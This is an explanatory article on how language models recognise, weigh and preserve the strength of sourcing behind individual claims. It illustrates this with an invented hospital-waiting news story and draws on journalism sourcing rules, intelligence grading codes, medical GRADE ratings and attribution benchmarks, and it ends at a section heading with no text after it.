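# Teaching language models to track how well each claim in a document is supported

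## What is the evidential grade of a claim, and why does one document contain several?

The *evidential grade* of a claim is the strength of its backing, as far as the document shows it: who makes the claim, how they know, what they gain if readers believe it, and whether anyone has checked. One document usually contains several grades because its claims come from different sources. A news article, for example, may report a government count, a rumour and a company's account of its own product within a few lines. Large language models are computer programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to write, summarise and answer questions. People now give them news articles, medical notes and research papers, and often read the summary instead of the original. Researchers study whether the models recognise differences in how well claims are supported and preserve them in what they write.

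Here is an invented news article of five sentences:

> (A) The average hospital wait is 41 days, according to health ministry figures. (B) A person familiar with the matter says the ministry will cancel its software contract. (C) Medisort, which sells the software, says it cuts waits by 30%. (D) About 2 million patients are affected each year. (E) A small study suggests the software may reduce missed appointments.

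A model with the job of shortening it might produce this:

> Hospital patients wait 41 days on average, a problem that affects 2 million people a year. The health ministry will cancel its contract for Medisort's software, which cuts waits by 30% and reduces missed appointments.

The summary has the right numbers and reads better than the original, but it omits that the 30% figure comes from the company that sells the product and that the cancellation is reported by only one unnamed person. It also leaves out the small study, along with the hedges "suggests" and "may" (words that make a text sound less sure). Readers of the summary may wonder why a ministry would drop software that cuts waits by nearly a third, when the original gives reason to doubt that it does.

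The 2 million figure is an *unsourced claim* in the article too, so the summary removed no source from it. But an attentive reader of the article could notice the missing source, because the four sentences around the figure each named some kind of source. That contrast is lost in the summary, where no sentence names a source.

Real tools make this kind of change. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM collections of up to 300 documents about the American legal fight over TikTok. One answer presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as an uncontested statement about the app's dangers. Some answers kept a hedge such as "is seen as" but omitted whose view it was. A journalist working from such an answer can't judge whether the speaker deserves trust.

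### Why the grades differ

A reporter can't use the same method to find out all five things in the hospital article. The ministry can count waiting times, so a statistic exists. To learn about a decision the ministry has not announced, the reporter needs an insider, who may talk only if the newspaper withholds their name. Medisort probably has the most data on its own product, but it also has a reason to present it favorably. Ordinary, competent reporting therefore produces claims with different grades. Radiology reports also mix grades, because the radiologist describes what the image shows and then suggests diseases that might explain it.

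The grade therefore belongs to the claim, and one score for the whole article would hide the differences between its claims. The ministry's figure comes from a named institution, but ministries also have an interest in reporting short waits, and the article doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. The insider may have seen the cancellation letter or may only have heard a rumour. Medisort is an *interested source*. It is hard to judge by instinct whether its figure ranks above or below the insider's remark, which is one reason medicine and intelligence analysis have formal scales.

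Some languages build part of this information into their grammar. In *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, a survey of 418 languages for the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, de Haan counts 237 with grammatical markers for the evidence behind a statement. A Turkish speaker who saw Ahmet arrive says *geldi*, and one who only learned of it afterwards says *gelmiş*. English relies on optional phrases such as "reportedly" or "the ministry said". A writer can delete the phrase and still have a grammatical sentence, so *attribution loss*, the rewriting of "X says P" as plain "P", leaves no visible sign.

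### What people confuse with the grade

A claim's grade describes how well it is supported, which is separate from whether it is true. The insider may be right, and the ministry may have miscounted. If the ministry did cancel the contract a week later, the summary's sentence would turn out to be true, but it would still have misled readers on the day about how weak the support was. A model that has only the article can often work out a claim's grade even when it has no way to find out whether the claim is true.

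Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, made a similar separation in an experiment. They took questions with known numerical answers, multiplied the true answer by a factor between one third and three, and told a model that one of 132 news outlets had given the result. Outlet and factor varied independently, so a highly rated outlet could be credited with a number three times the true answer, and a poorly rated one with the exact answer. They scored separately whether models changed their answers more for reliable outlets and whether models changed them more when the new number was more accurate than their own.

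The ratings in that experiment apply to whole outlets, and a publisher's reputation is also different from a claim's evidential grade. All five sentences about hospital waits come from the same newspaper on the same day, so rating the newspaper would give Medisort's sales figure the same mark as the ministry's count. A tabloid with a poor record can still reprint an official table accurately. Reputation does matter for the anonymous remark, because readers cannot judge the speaker themselves and have to rely on the editors to have done so.

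Expressed certainty, or how sure a claim sounds, can also mislead readers about how well the claim is supported, even though careful writers fit their wording to their evidence. Medisort's claim has no hedge, and the study's has two. But the article gives only the seller's word for the 30%, while the hedged claim comes from a study whose result was reported cautiously. A reader who judged by tone would wrongly rank Medisort's claim above the study's.

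Linguists such as de Haan similarly distinguish evidentiality, which concerns the evidence a speaker has, from epistemic modality, which concerns the speaker's degree of confidence. But speakers' trust in a source also affects which form they choose. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026), 75 native speakers completed sentences based on a trustworthy or a doubtful source, such as a text message from the municipality or the lady next door for information about the water supply. Both sources are second-hand, so the textbook rule calls for the ending *-miş* in both cases. Yet among people who used either *-miş* or the firmer *-di*, 68% of completions had *-di* after a trustworthy source, compared with 52% after a doubtful one. Ten language models showed no stable pattern on the same kind of sentence, and some shifted in the opposite direction.

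*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats expressed certainty as separate from whether a claim is true, and uses the term *certainty distortion* for a change in that certainty during a rewrite that should preserve meaning. In one of its examples, a radiology report gives chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small model, paraphrased the sentence to say that the disease was the cause. The claim's evidential grade stayed the same because the X-ray had not changed, but a clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the disease too early.

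A claim's evidential grade also differs from the model's own confidence, which is the probability it gives that its answer is right. If a model is asked what Medisort says about waiting times, it can answer "a 30% cut" with near certainty and be correct, because it can read the sentence in the article. That doesn't establish whether the software works. Conversely, the model may report low confidence in the 41-day figure, the best-sourced claim in the article, if it conflicts with an older number from the model's training.

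Researchers judge a model's confidence by its *calibration*. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models averaged 88% confidence but 79% correct answers. The models were most overconfident on hard questions. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they averaged 34% confidence, although the chance of being right, based on actuarial tables, was below 10%.

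High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models four-option questions and used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Somebody who guesses blindly and honestly states 25% every time can expect a score of 0.1875:

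0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

Five of the 15 models did worse than that, some of them despite reasonable accuracy.

All such scores require known answers, which a reader of news rarely has. Nobody can check the claim about the cancellation until the ministry acts. We therefore use "calibrated" in a slightly different sense. A *calibrated summary* is as certain as its source warrants, whatever later proves true.

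### Four abilities

A model needs four abilities to keep a claim at its proper strength. It has to *recognise* the grade, which for the 30% figure means noticing that the claim comes from Medisort, which sells the software. It has to *judge* how strong that evidence is, and a seller's figure is weaker than one from an independent trial. It has to *give weight* accordingly, so that when a hospital manager asks whether to buy the software, the answer relies little on the 30% figure. Finally, it has to *convey* the grade, so that the manager can see what the answer is based on.

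A model can have some of these without the others. It can copy "Medisort says" word for word, which conveys the attribution but takes no judgement, and may then recommend the purchase because of the 30% figure.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) provides the clearest demonstration. Pradhan and Goley wrote workplace chat threads in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. In some threads, one source backed its estimate with an impossible statistic, a 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only that claim and was asked to review the statistics, it identified the flaw every time. In one review, it estimated that the interval was 50 to 60 times narrower than plausible.

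The result was different in a chat thread where the other sources put customer retention at about 82% and an analyst with an impossibly narrow interval put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that "something seems off", but still decided to give the analyst's figure significant weight and estimated 52–55%. Recognition and judgement had worked, at least in part, but the weighting failed. The sign of a problem was in the content of the claim, which shows that judging strength involves more than asking who is speaking. Pradhan and Goley borrow a distinction from the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues between vigilance about the speaker and vigilance about whether the content holds together.

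A model can also respond to a source label without showing sound judgement. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, presented the same new information after either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and measured how far it moved a model's probability for a related statement. In 13 of 15 set-ups, the movement in the correct direction was 2 to 9 points smaller with the hearsay wording. The data specify only the direction in which the probability should move, so they cannot show whether this discount was the right size. In several set-ups the hearsay wording also led to more movements in the wrong direction, which we would not expect if the model were simply discounting a weak source.

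### How text reaches a model, and how developers change its behaviour

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes making a model in stages. During *pre-training*, the model processes an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its *weights*, the internal numbers that determine its output (unrelated to the weight a model gives a claim). The information a model absorbs this way usually has no usable record of its source.

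The *prompt* is the text that a user or another program gives the finished model, such as the hospital article and a request to summarise it. Processing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The attributions are in the text, but the model may fail to use them.

With *retrieval*, a system responds to a question by searching the web or a company's files and adding what it finds to the prompt. Many systems fetch short passages instead of whole documents. This can lead to wrong grades, because a passage with an impressive figure may leave out an earlier line that reveals who sells the product.

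*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A developer could collect articles with summaries that keep every attribution, and train the model to write summaries the same way. In *reward-based training*, or reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

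Human preference ratings and automatic checks are both poorly suited to scoring evidential grades. People may well prefer a smoother summary that leaves out the attributions, and Pradhan and Goley suspect that models trained on human preferences learn to favour the appearance of statistical rigour because people do. Automatic checks can't calculate whether "may reduce" was the right strength for a claim the way they can calculate a sum.

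Researchers therefore often use a *model judge*, a language model that scores the output of another. Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether an original text or its rewrite sounds more certain. The judge sees the two texts without labels and rates them on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If it picks a different text each time, the result counts as a tie.

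They compared the judge with 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. The people agreed only weakly with one another, at about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with the group's average, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's. That makes the judge good enough for averages over many texts but unreliable for any single sentence. The judge also measures only whether certainty changed between two texts. If the hospital article had overstated the small study, a summary that repeated the overstatement would count as faithful.

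## What scale should claims be graded on?

A developer who wants a model to keep track of how well each claim is supported has to choose a scale for recording it. News agencies, intelligence services and medical reviewers have worked on versions of this problem for decades. Their schemes don't all grade the same thing, and they go beyond the obvious approach of ranking sources by type, with official statistics near the top, company claims in the middle and anonymous remarks near the bottom.

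### Newsroom rules on anonymous sources

A news agency judges a claim before publication to decide whether readers will see it at all. The Associated Press's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* allows unnamed people to supply information but not opinion. The information must be vital to the story and unavailable any other way, and the source must be reliable and well placed to know it. AP also routinely requires more than one independent source, and a manager must approve. Reuters' *Standards & Values* allows a story from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases, when the source is trusted and has direct knowledge, and the story needs special authorisation.

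Claim B in the hospital article, that the ministry will cancel its contract, would therefore be more credible in a Reuters story than on a site with no such rules. Reuters journalists would have considered the insider's track record, position and motive, though readers can't tell that from the phrase "a person familiar with the matter". Reporters can often explain how a source knows something without identifying them. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* suggests replacing "an anonymous source" with, for example, "a person who read the board meeting minutes and saw the filing".

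AP's rules also affect how to read claim D, the unsourced 2 million. AP reporters must attribute any disputable fact that they didn't witness, gather or confirm themselves. An unsourced number in an AP story may therefore be one the reporters confirmed, while the same sentence elsewhere may repeat a number that somebody copied from an old press release.

Reuters once came close to a simple ranking of sources. In the April 2008 edition of its handbook, it told journalists that a named source is "always preferable" to an unnamed one and that "anonymous sources are the weakest sources". A later edition changed "always" to "in most circumstances" and dropped the sentence about the weakest sources from that passage. The softer wording allows for cases where an anonymous source is better, such as an insider who has read the minutes of a meeting and contradicts a named spokesperson who hasn't.

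### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services have used the Admiralty code since the 1940s to give each report a letter for its source and a number for its content. In the U.S. Army's *FM 2-22.3* (2006), a manual for soldiers who gather intelligence from people, the letters run from A (reliable) to E (unreliable), based on what the source has reported before. The numbers run from 1, for information that other independent sources confirm, to 5, for information that is illogical and contradicts what else is known. A 6 means there is no basis for judging the information. An F means the source has no history to judge it by, and the manual warns that such a source isn't necessarily untrustworthy.

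Dragos's *STANAG 2511* reproduces NATO's 2003 definitions, under which the rater considers the letter and the number independently. A probably true report from a usually reliable source gets B2, while a report from the same source with no basis for comparison gets B6.

The separation is useful for the hospital article, where readers have no history for the insider (F) but might find the remark plausible. But the code has no separate place to record a source's conflict of interest. If Medisort's figures for earlier products held up, the company could earn a B even though it now has a product to sell, though a rater might mark it down for doubtful trustworthiness. The number largely measures how well a report fits what is already known. Under NATO's definitions, information that positively contradicts earlier reports gets a 5, so if the ministry had praised the software last month, a true report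 of the cancellation could start out near the bottom of the scale.

Raters also find it hard to keep the two judgements apart. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1968 study in which people assigning the codes mostly chose matching pairs, such as B2 or C3. It also describes a 1975 experiment in which US army captains compared pairs of coded reports and later estimated a probability for each code. In a third of cases, the probabilities either contradicted the captain's earlier choice or did not distinguish the two reports.

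Kelly and colleagues asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people to rate information by its code alone. They compared A5, an improbable report from a reliable source, with E1, a confirmed report from an unreliable one. The analysts thought E1 slightly more likely to be accurate, yet they called A5 more trustworthy. The other participants also found A5 more trustworthy, but showed no clear difference on accuracy. The order of two reports can therefore depend on whether people are judging accuracy or trustworthiness. A single scale can rank reports by only one of these, and readers can't tell which from the scale itself.

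### Directive 206

American intelligence agencies also describe their sources in words. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, sets the rules in *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, better known as Intelligence Community Directive 206. Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a judgement depends on one. They also write a *source descriptor*, a short account of whatever affects the source's quality. It may cover the source's access, motive, possible bias or expertise, the age of the information, and possible deception. For claim C, an analyst might write: "Medisort sells the software and did not explain how it measured the reduction."

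Several of the directive's rules would suit a model that writes summaries. If the text names a source, the descriptor should also appear in the text, clearly attached to that source. Analysts who substantially change a descriptor taken from an intelligence report have to say so and give a reason. A summariser following that rule couldn't change "a person familiar with the matter" to "officials" without disclosing and explaining the change. The directive also strongly encourages a statement about the sources as a whole, including which ones matter most to the conclusions and which support or contradict each other.

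The agencies remove all this before releasing a report to the public, so an outsider sees the conclusion without the descriptors, much like someone reading an unattributed AI summary.

### GRADE

Medical reviewers use a scheme called GRADE to rate all the studies on one outcome together. *GRADE Guidelines* (Balshem, Helfand and colleagues, 2011) defines four levels by how much reviewers trust the estimated effect. At *high*, they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. At *moderate*, they believe it is probably close but might be substantially different. At *low*, their confidence in the estimate is limited, and at *very low*, they believe the true effect is likely to be substantially different.

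Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, start at high. Observational studies, which only watch what happens, start at low. Reviewers then move the evidence down, by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one. There are five reasons to do so:

- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- results that disagree with one another
- patients, treatments or outcomes that don't match the question
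- too little data for a precise estimate
- signs that unfavourable results went unpublished

Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence. They can raise it by one level if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and by two if it changes the risk fivefold. Larger effects at larger doses also support a higher rating, as do known biases that would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

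Claim E shows how much information assigning a GRADE level takes. Suppose the small study was the only one on missed appointments, and that it was a randomised trial with 60 patients. The evidence would start at high and drop to moderate because 60 patients can't give a precise estimate. If all of them attended an eye clinic and the question concerns hospitals in general, it would drop again, to low. If the researchers had instead compared clinics that bought the software with clinics that didn't, the evidence would start at low and fall to very low for imprecision alone. The newspaper's sentence, "a small study suggests the software may reduce missed appointments", fits either case, so a model with only the article lacks the information to assign a GRADE level. Even with the full studies, the steps require enough judgement to be a demanding test for models.

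GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of a recommendation. A panel can strongly recommend a cheap, harmless measure on weak evidence, or hesitate to recommend an expensive one despite good evidence. Similarly, a hospital manager might delay a purchase for a week because of the insider's remark, since the delay would do little harm, without believing that the cancellation is certain.

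### What linguists record

De Haan's survey includes 237 languages whose grammar marks how a speaker knows something. Of these, 166 mark only indirect evidence, such as hearsay or inference, and 71 mark both direct and indirect evidence. Some languages make finer distinctions. *Evidentials in the Tuyuca Verb* (Barnes, 1984) describes five verb endings in Tuyuca, a language of Colombia and Brazil. A speaker who says that a man played football has to choose an ending that shows whether they saw him play, heard the game, found traces of it, learned of it from someone else or assume it because he usually plays.

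In a language like this, the insider in claim B would have to say whether they saw the cancellation letter or heard about it, which the English sentence leaves out. This would help much less with claim C, because Medisort could truthfully use a first-hand form for its own measurements, and listeners would learn nothing from the ending about the company's interest in the result.

*FactBank* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2009) instead records how committed each source is to what the text reports, across 208 news documents with about 9,500 events. For each event, annotators marked whether a source presents it as certain, probable or possible, or takes no position, and whether the source says it happened or didn't. One event can have several values, because the newspaper counts as a source alongside the people it quotes. For example, if a newspaper writes "Medisort says it cuts waits by 30%", Medisort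 presents the cut as certain and the newspaper takes no position.

Claims A and C would get the same FactBank values. The ministry is certain of its 41 days and Medisort is certain of its 30%, while the newspaper commits to neither figure. Claim D would rate as the firmest in the article, because the newspaper states the 2 million in its own voice. FactBank's values describe what each source commits to, and a good summary has to preserve that. But a developer who used the values as grades of evidence would rank the unsourced number above the government statistic.

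### Why a single ladder fails

The obvious scale, which ranks claims by outward signs of reliability, has well-known exceptions at every level. In October 2009, Greece raised its official figure for the 2008 government deficit from 5.0% to 7.7% of national output, according to a European Commission report from January 2010. The original figure would have ranked high on such a scale because it came from a named institution, belonged to an official series and was given to one decimal place.

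Anonymous sources vary even more. "Deep Throat", who guided the *Washington Post*'s reporting on Watergate, was the FBI official Mark Felt. An editor in Newswatch's *Many newspapers never permit use of anonymous sources* (2005) would still have refused such a source, partly because of doubts about Felt's motives and the FBI's internal politics. Those doubts were reasonable, but Felt was well placed to know. The Ethical Journalism Network describes how the *New York Times* reporter Judith Miller based stories about Iraqi weapons in 2001 and 2002 on false information from unnamed sources, some of them at the White House. A scale that ranks sources by anonymity gives Felt and Miller's sources the same grade, and if it gives extra credit for high office, it may well rank the White House sources above Felt.

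Companies can have excellent evidence too. In November 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their Covid-19 vaccine was 95% effective. Both stood to earn billions from it, but the figure came from a randomised trial with more than 43,000 participants, and regulators examined the data before they authorised the vaccine. Medisort's 30% might come from a similar trial or from three customers selected because they were the most satisfied.

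Using the ladder is reasonable, despite its exceptions, when a model knows only the type of source and the order holds on average. An official statistic probably deserves more trust than a random anonymous remark. But documents usually contain more information than the source type, and a ladder discards the details that would identify an exception, such as a trial behind the company's figure or minutes that the insider has read.

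### A newspaper that cites an agency that cites an official

A claim can also pass through several sources. Suppose that the day after the hospital article appears, another newspaper writes: "The health ministry will cancel its software contract, a news agency reported, citing an official who asked not to be named." The official is responsible for the claim that the contract will be cancelled, the agency for the claim that an official said so, and the newspaper only for the claim that the agency reported it. In FactBank's terms, the official is certain about the cancellation and neither news organisation takes a position on it.

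Professional guides disagree about how much of such a chain to show. *Using Confidential Sources*, from RTDNA, an American association of broadcast journalists, tells reporters to credit the other outlet and describe its sources as clearly as possible, which keeps both links visible. *Teaching Media Sourcing Literacy Through Annotations* (Vincent, 2025), a guide for students who label sources in news stories, treats another news organisation as the source when a journalist relies on its report. Similarly, if a person describes a document to a reporter, the person is the source, and the document counts as one only if the reporter has read it. By contrast, Directive 206 tells analysts to cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form, so an analyst would cite the agency rather than the newspaper.

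An invented calculation shows which link matters most. Say the newspaper repeats agency reports correctly 99% of the time, the agency quotes officials correctly 97% of the time, and officials who speak like this are right 70% of the time. If these errors are independent and any error makes the claim false, the chance that the claim is true is:

0.99 × 0.97 × 0.70 ≈ 0.67

Even if the newspaper and the agency were flawless, that figure would rise only to 0.70. The summary "the newspaper reported that the ministry will cancel the contract" therefore attributes the claim to one of the strongest links and leaves out the official, who accounts for most of the doubt.

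Chains can also make one source look like several. If three newspapers repeat the agency's story, a model that searches the web will find four reports of the cancellation. NATO's definition of "confirmed by other sources" guards against this by requiring certainty that the new information has a different origin from the old, so four articles that all go back to the same official don't qualify. To apply this test, a model needs the claim's *provenance*, the record of where it came from, including every intermediary.

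### A record with separate fields

The schemes above suggest at least five things to record about a claim: who speaks, how they know, what they gain, who checked and how sure they sound. Speaker and basis of knowledge need separate fields because one person can know different things in different ways. A doctor, for example, can be an expert on a disease and an eyewitness to a crowded waiting room. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2026) separates expert testimony from eyewitness accounts in fact-checking articles by whether the speaker's credibility comes from recognised expertise or direct experience. Datasets of news sources, such as FactAppeal and the Santa Clara benchmark, have categories that could fill part of the record.

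For the hospital article, the record looks like this:

| Claim | Speaker | Basis of knowledge | Interest | Checking | Expressed certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 41-day wait | Health ministry | Ministry figures, method not given | Short waits make it look good | None reported | High |
| B: contract will end | One unnamed person | "Familiar with the matter", perhaps second-hand | Unknown | None reported | High ("will") |
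| C: waits fall by 30% | Medisort | Not given | Sells the software | None reported | High |
| D: 2 million patients | Not given | Not given | Unknown | None reported | High, though "about" shows rounding |
| E: fewer missed appointments | Unnamed researchers | Small study, design not given | Unknown, funder not named | None reported | Low ("suggests", "may") |

Many of the entries are blank, and a model has to leave them that way. "None reported" means only that the article doesn't mention a check, just as an F in the Admiralty code means only that a source's reliability can't be judged. If a model guessed that the researchers in claim E were independent, it would be adding evidence that isn't in the article.

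The record is enough to rank some claims. One claim clearly has better support than another if it is at least as strong on speaker, basis, interest and checking, and stronger on at least one of them. Expressed certainty doesn't count because it isn't support. A therefore ranks above C. Both come from named organisations and neither reports a check, but the ministry's figure has a stated basis and the ministry less obviously has something to sell. B and C have no clear order. Medisort, unlike the insider, is named and can answer for its figure, but it has a known interest and the insider may have none. A ladder would have to put one above the other. With the record, they can stay unranked until somebody finds out more, for instance that the insider works for one of Medisort's competitors.

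With 25 entries for five sentences, the full record is too long to read as a summary. A system could store all of it and show only the field that matters most for each claim. That is probably the interest for C and the single unnamed source for B.

### Should a model pass on the attribution or give a verdict?

Designers disagree about whether to show the reader a grade. A model can state one, such as "weak evidence", or it can write "Medisort, which sells the software, says it cuts waits by 30%" and leave the judgement to the reader.

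Attributing a claim to its source lets readers use knowledge that the model lacks. A hospital manager, for example, may remember whether Medisort's last set of figures was accurate. Attributions are also easier to check. Anyone with the article can confirm that Medisort made the claim, whereas "weak evidence" depends on a scale that the reader can't see. Even professional fact-checkers don't share one scale. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues collected 5,170 French and 3,555 German fact-checks and had to convert their ratings, which ranged from true-or-false labels to numbers and free text, into four common labels. They also cite interviews in which fact-checkers distrusted automated tools, partly because the tools don't explain their results well enough.

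A verdict such as "weak evidence" is also a claim in its own right, made by the model. It has its own basis, and it may reflect a commercial interest if the company that built the model also sells hospital software. A model that habitually overrates official sources will repeat that mistake for every reader who uses it, while human readers make different mistakes from one another.

But leaving the judgement to readers assumes that they can make it. GRADE exists because a busy doctor can't read and compare forty trials. Few people outside journalism know what a news agency requires before it prints "a person familiar with the matter". Even when a summary attributes each claim to the ministry, Medisort or a study, the claims can all seem to deserve equal weight, and anyone who has to make a decision needs help to see that they don't. The army captains' inconsistent readings of the Admiralty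 code weaken both positions, since people may misread a grade as easily as a description.

Attribution is the safer default, because a reader can judge an attributed claim but can't recover the source from a bare verdict. When somebody asks for a decision, the model should add a verdict and give the reason. For the manager, it could write, "Medisort, which sells the software, says it cuts waits by 30%. The article reports no independent check, so the figure is a weak reason to buy." A manager who knows of an independent trial can ignore the verdict and still use the rest.

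## Can models recognise how each claim is sourced?

To fill in a record like the one for the hospital article, a model has to notice which sentences have a source and identify each source. Models do this well when a sentence contains a name, quotation marks and "said". They miss more sources when the source is a vague group or the verb is unusual, and they are poor at finding the words that explain why a reporter used a source. Those words, such as "which sells the software", are often the most useful evidence for grading a claim.

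### From quotations to sources

The easiest version of the task is identifying who said a quotation. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) describes a model that names the right speaker for 94.5% of quotations in novels. News articles also paraphrase people. CJR's *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits* describes a test of seven models on 20 articles about the war in Afghanistan, in which researchers had marked every direct and paraphrased quotation by hand. The two best models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an F1 score of 94%.

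F1 combines precision (P), the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall (R), the share of the right answers that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Say an article contains 16 quotations and a model lists 10, of which 8 are real. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62.

Attribution research covers more than quotations. PARC 3.0, which Pareti released in 2016, labels about 20,000 attributions and splits each into a source, a cue and the content. In claim C these are "Medisort", "says" and "it cuts waits by 30%". In 2018, Newell, Margolin and Ruths re-annotated 56 of PARC's articles for *An Attribution Relations Corpus for Political News* and found that the original annotators had missed most of the attributions. Less common cues are easier to miss, and Newell and colleagues warned that a model trained on such labels would learn to miss them too.

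Their own corpus, PolNeAR, has about twice as many attributions per word, but it leaves out attributions nested inside others. In "She said he plans to appeal", PolNeAR records what she said but not the plan she attributes to him. Newell and colleagues were studying journalists, who are responsible for their own reporting but not for what their sources say about others. The inner attribution can matter more for evidential grades, as with the official whom the news agency cited.

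Spangher, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles*, added sentences that have a source but no cue word. One of their examples reports that cities imposed curfews. The sentence has no word like "said", but a curfew requires an official order that a reporter can look up. A GPT-3 model they fine-tuned on their 1,304 articles correctly named the source, or recognised that there was none, for 83% of sentences. It scored above 92% on direct and indirect quotations but 78% on information from published works and press reports.

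Their two annotators agreed well on who the source was (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on how the information had reached the reporter (0.45), for example through an interview, a public statement or a court hearing. How the information arrived is close to the "basis of knowledge" field in the hospital record, so even people may find that field hard to fill in reliably.

### The Santa Clara benchmark

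The most direct test of off-the-shelf language models comes from Santa Clara University in California. Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, gave 13 models 43 articles from local, national and specialist news outlets. Trained students had marked 645 sourced statements in them. For each statement, both the students and the models recorded five elements:

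- the statement itself
- the type of source: named person, named organisation, document, anonymous source, unnamed person or unnamed group
- the source's name
- the source's title, such as "mayor"
- the "source justification", which is the text that explains why the source is in the story, such as what they witnessed or what stake they have in it

Two students separately annotated six of the articles, and their agreement was at least 0.88 on every element. The models did well on some elements and badly on others. This table shows eight of the 13, with a calculated column for statements that a model both found and assigned to the right type:

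| Model | Statements found | Type correct, if found | Found and type correct | Justification correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 89% | 74% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 88% | 71% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 91% | 71% | 39% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 77% | 91% | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 90% | 67% | 41% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 73% | 93% | 68% | 42% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 91% | 60% | 28% |
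| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 92% | 57% | 49% |

The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' results summary, *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* (2026), treats finding 80% of statements as the minimum for practical use. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that level.

### How the scoring works

A model's answer rarely matches a student's character for character, so a program decides whether the two texts are close enough. For statements, titles and justifications, it turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates how similar the lists are, with 1 for identical meaning. A statement counts as found if the similarity is at least 0.8, while titles and justifications need only 0.55. Names have to match in spelling by at least 80%, and the type has to match exactly.

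In *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing*, Vincent, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain the method in more detail for an earlier version of the benchmark with 34 articles and six models. For longer texts, the program compares every sentence in the student's answer with every sentence in the model's and keeps the highest similarity. Strict marking is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores on justifications, since a model can get credit for one right sentence among several irrelevant ones.

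The score for statements is also generous in that it does not penalise extra ones. It divides the number of statements the model found by the number the students marked, so a model that listed every sentence in an article could score close to 100%. Because this measures only recall, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84% here is not comparable with its F1 of 94% on the Afghanistan articles. The benchmark also includes documents and implied attributions, which the Afghanistan test did not set out to cover.

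The 2025 formulas divide the number of correct types by the number of statements the model found, so a missed statement doesn't lower the score for source type. The 2026 figures must work the same way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only 62% of the statements, so it could not have scored 92% on type if the missed ones had counted as errors. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of all sourced statements that it both found and assigned to the right type is about:

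0.837 × 0.886 ≈ 0.74

This is approximate because both scores are averages over articles. For the six models in the 2025 paper, the same multiplication gives results within about one percentage point of the combined rates that Vincent and colleagues calculated.

ChatGPT-4o had the highest score for source type, but when missed statements are counted, it drops to 68%, behind models that found more statements. The source-type score covers only the statements a model found, so a model that finds only the plainest ones is tested only on those. This may partly explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored so well on source type despite finding the fewest statements.

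The 90% figure is also less impressive than it looks because most of the sources are of one type. Named people account for 384 of the 645 annotations, so a program that always answered "named person" would be right about 60% of the time. Only 17 annotations (2.6%) concern anonymous sources, so a model could get the type wrong for all of them and still score 97% overall. The benchmark therefore can't establish how reliably models would recognise the insider in claim B.

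Vincent and colleagues' 2025 paper has some informal evidence on this. The models could usually recognise phrases such as "people familiar with the board's deliberations". But when an insider had leaked a document to a reporter, the models at first named a person who appeared in the document as the source. Adding examples to the prompt helped. In the hospital article, an error like that could make a leak about the ministry look like a statement by the ministry.

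### What the models miss

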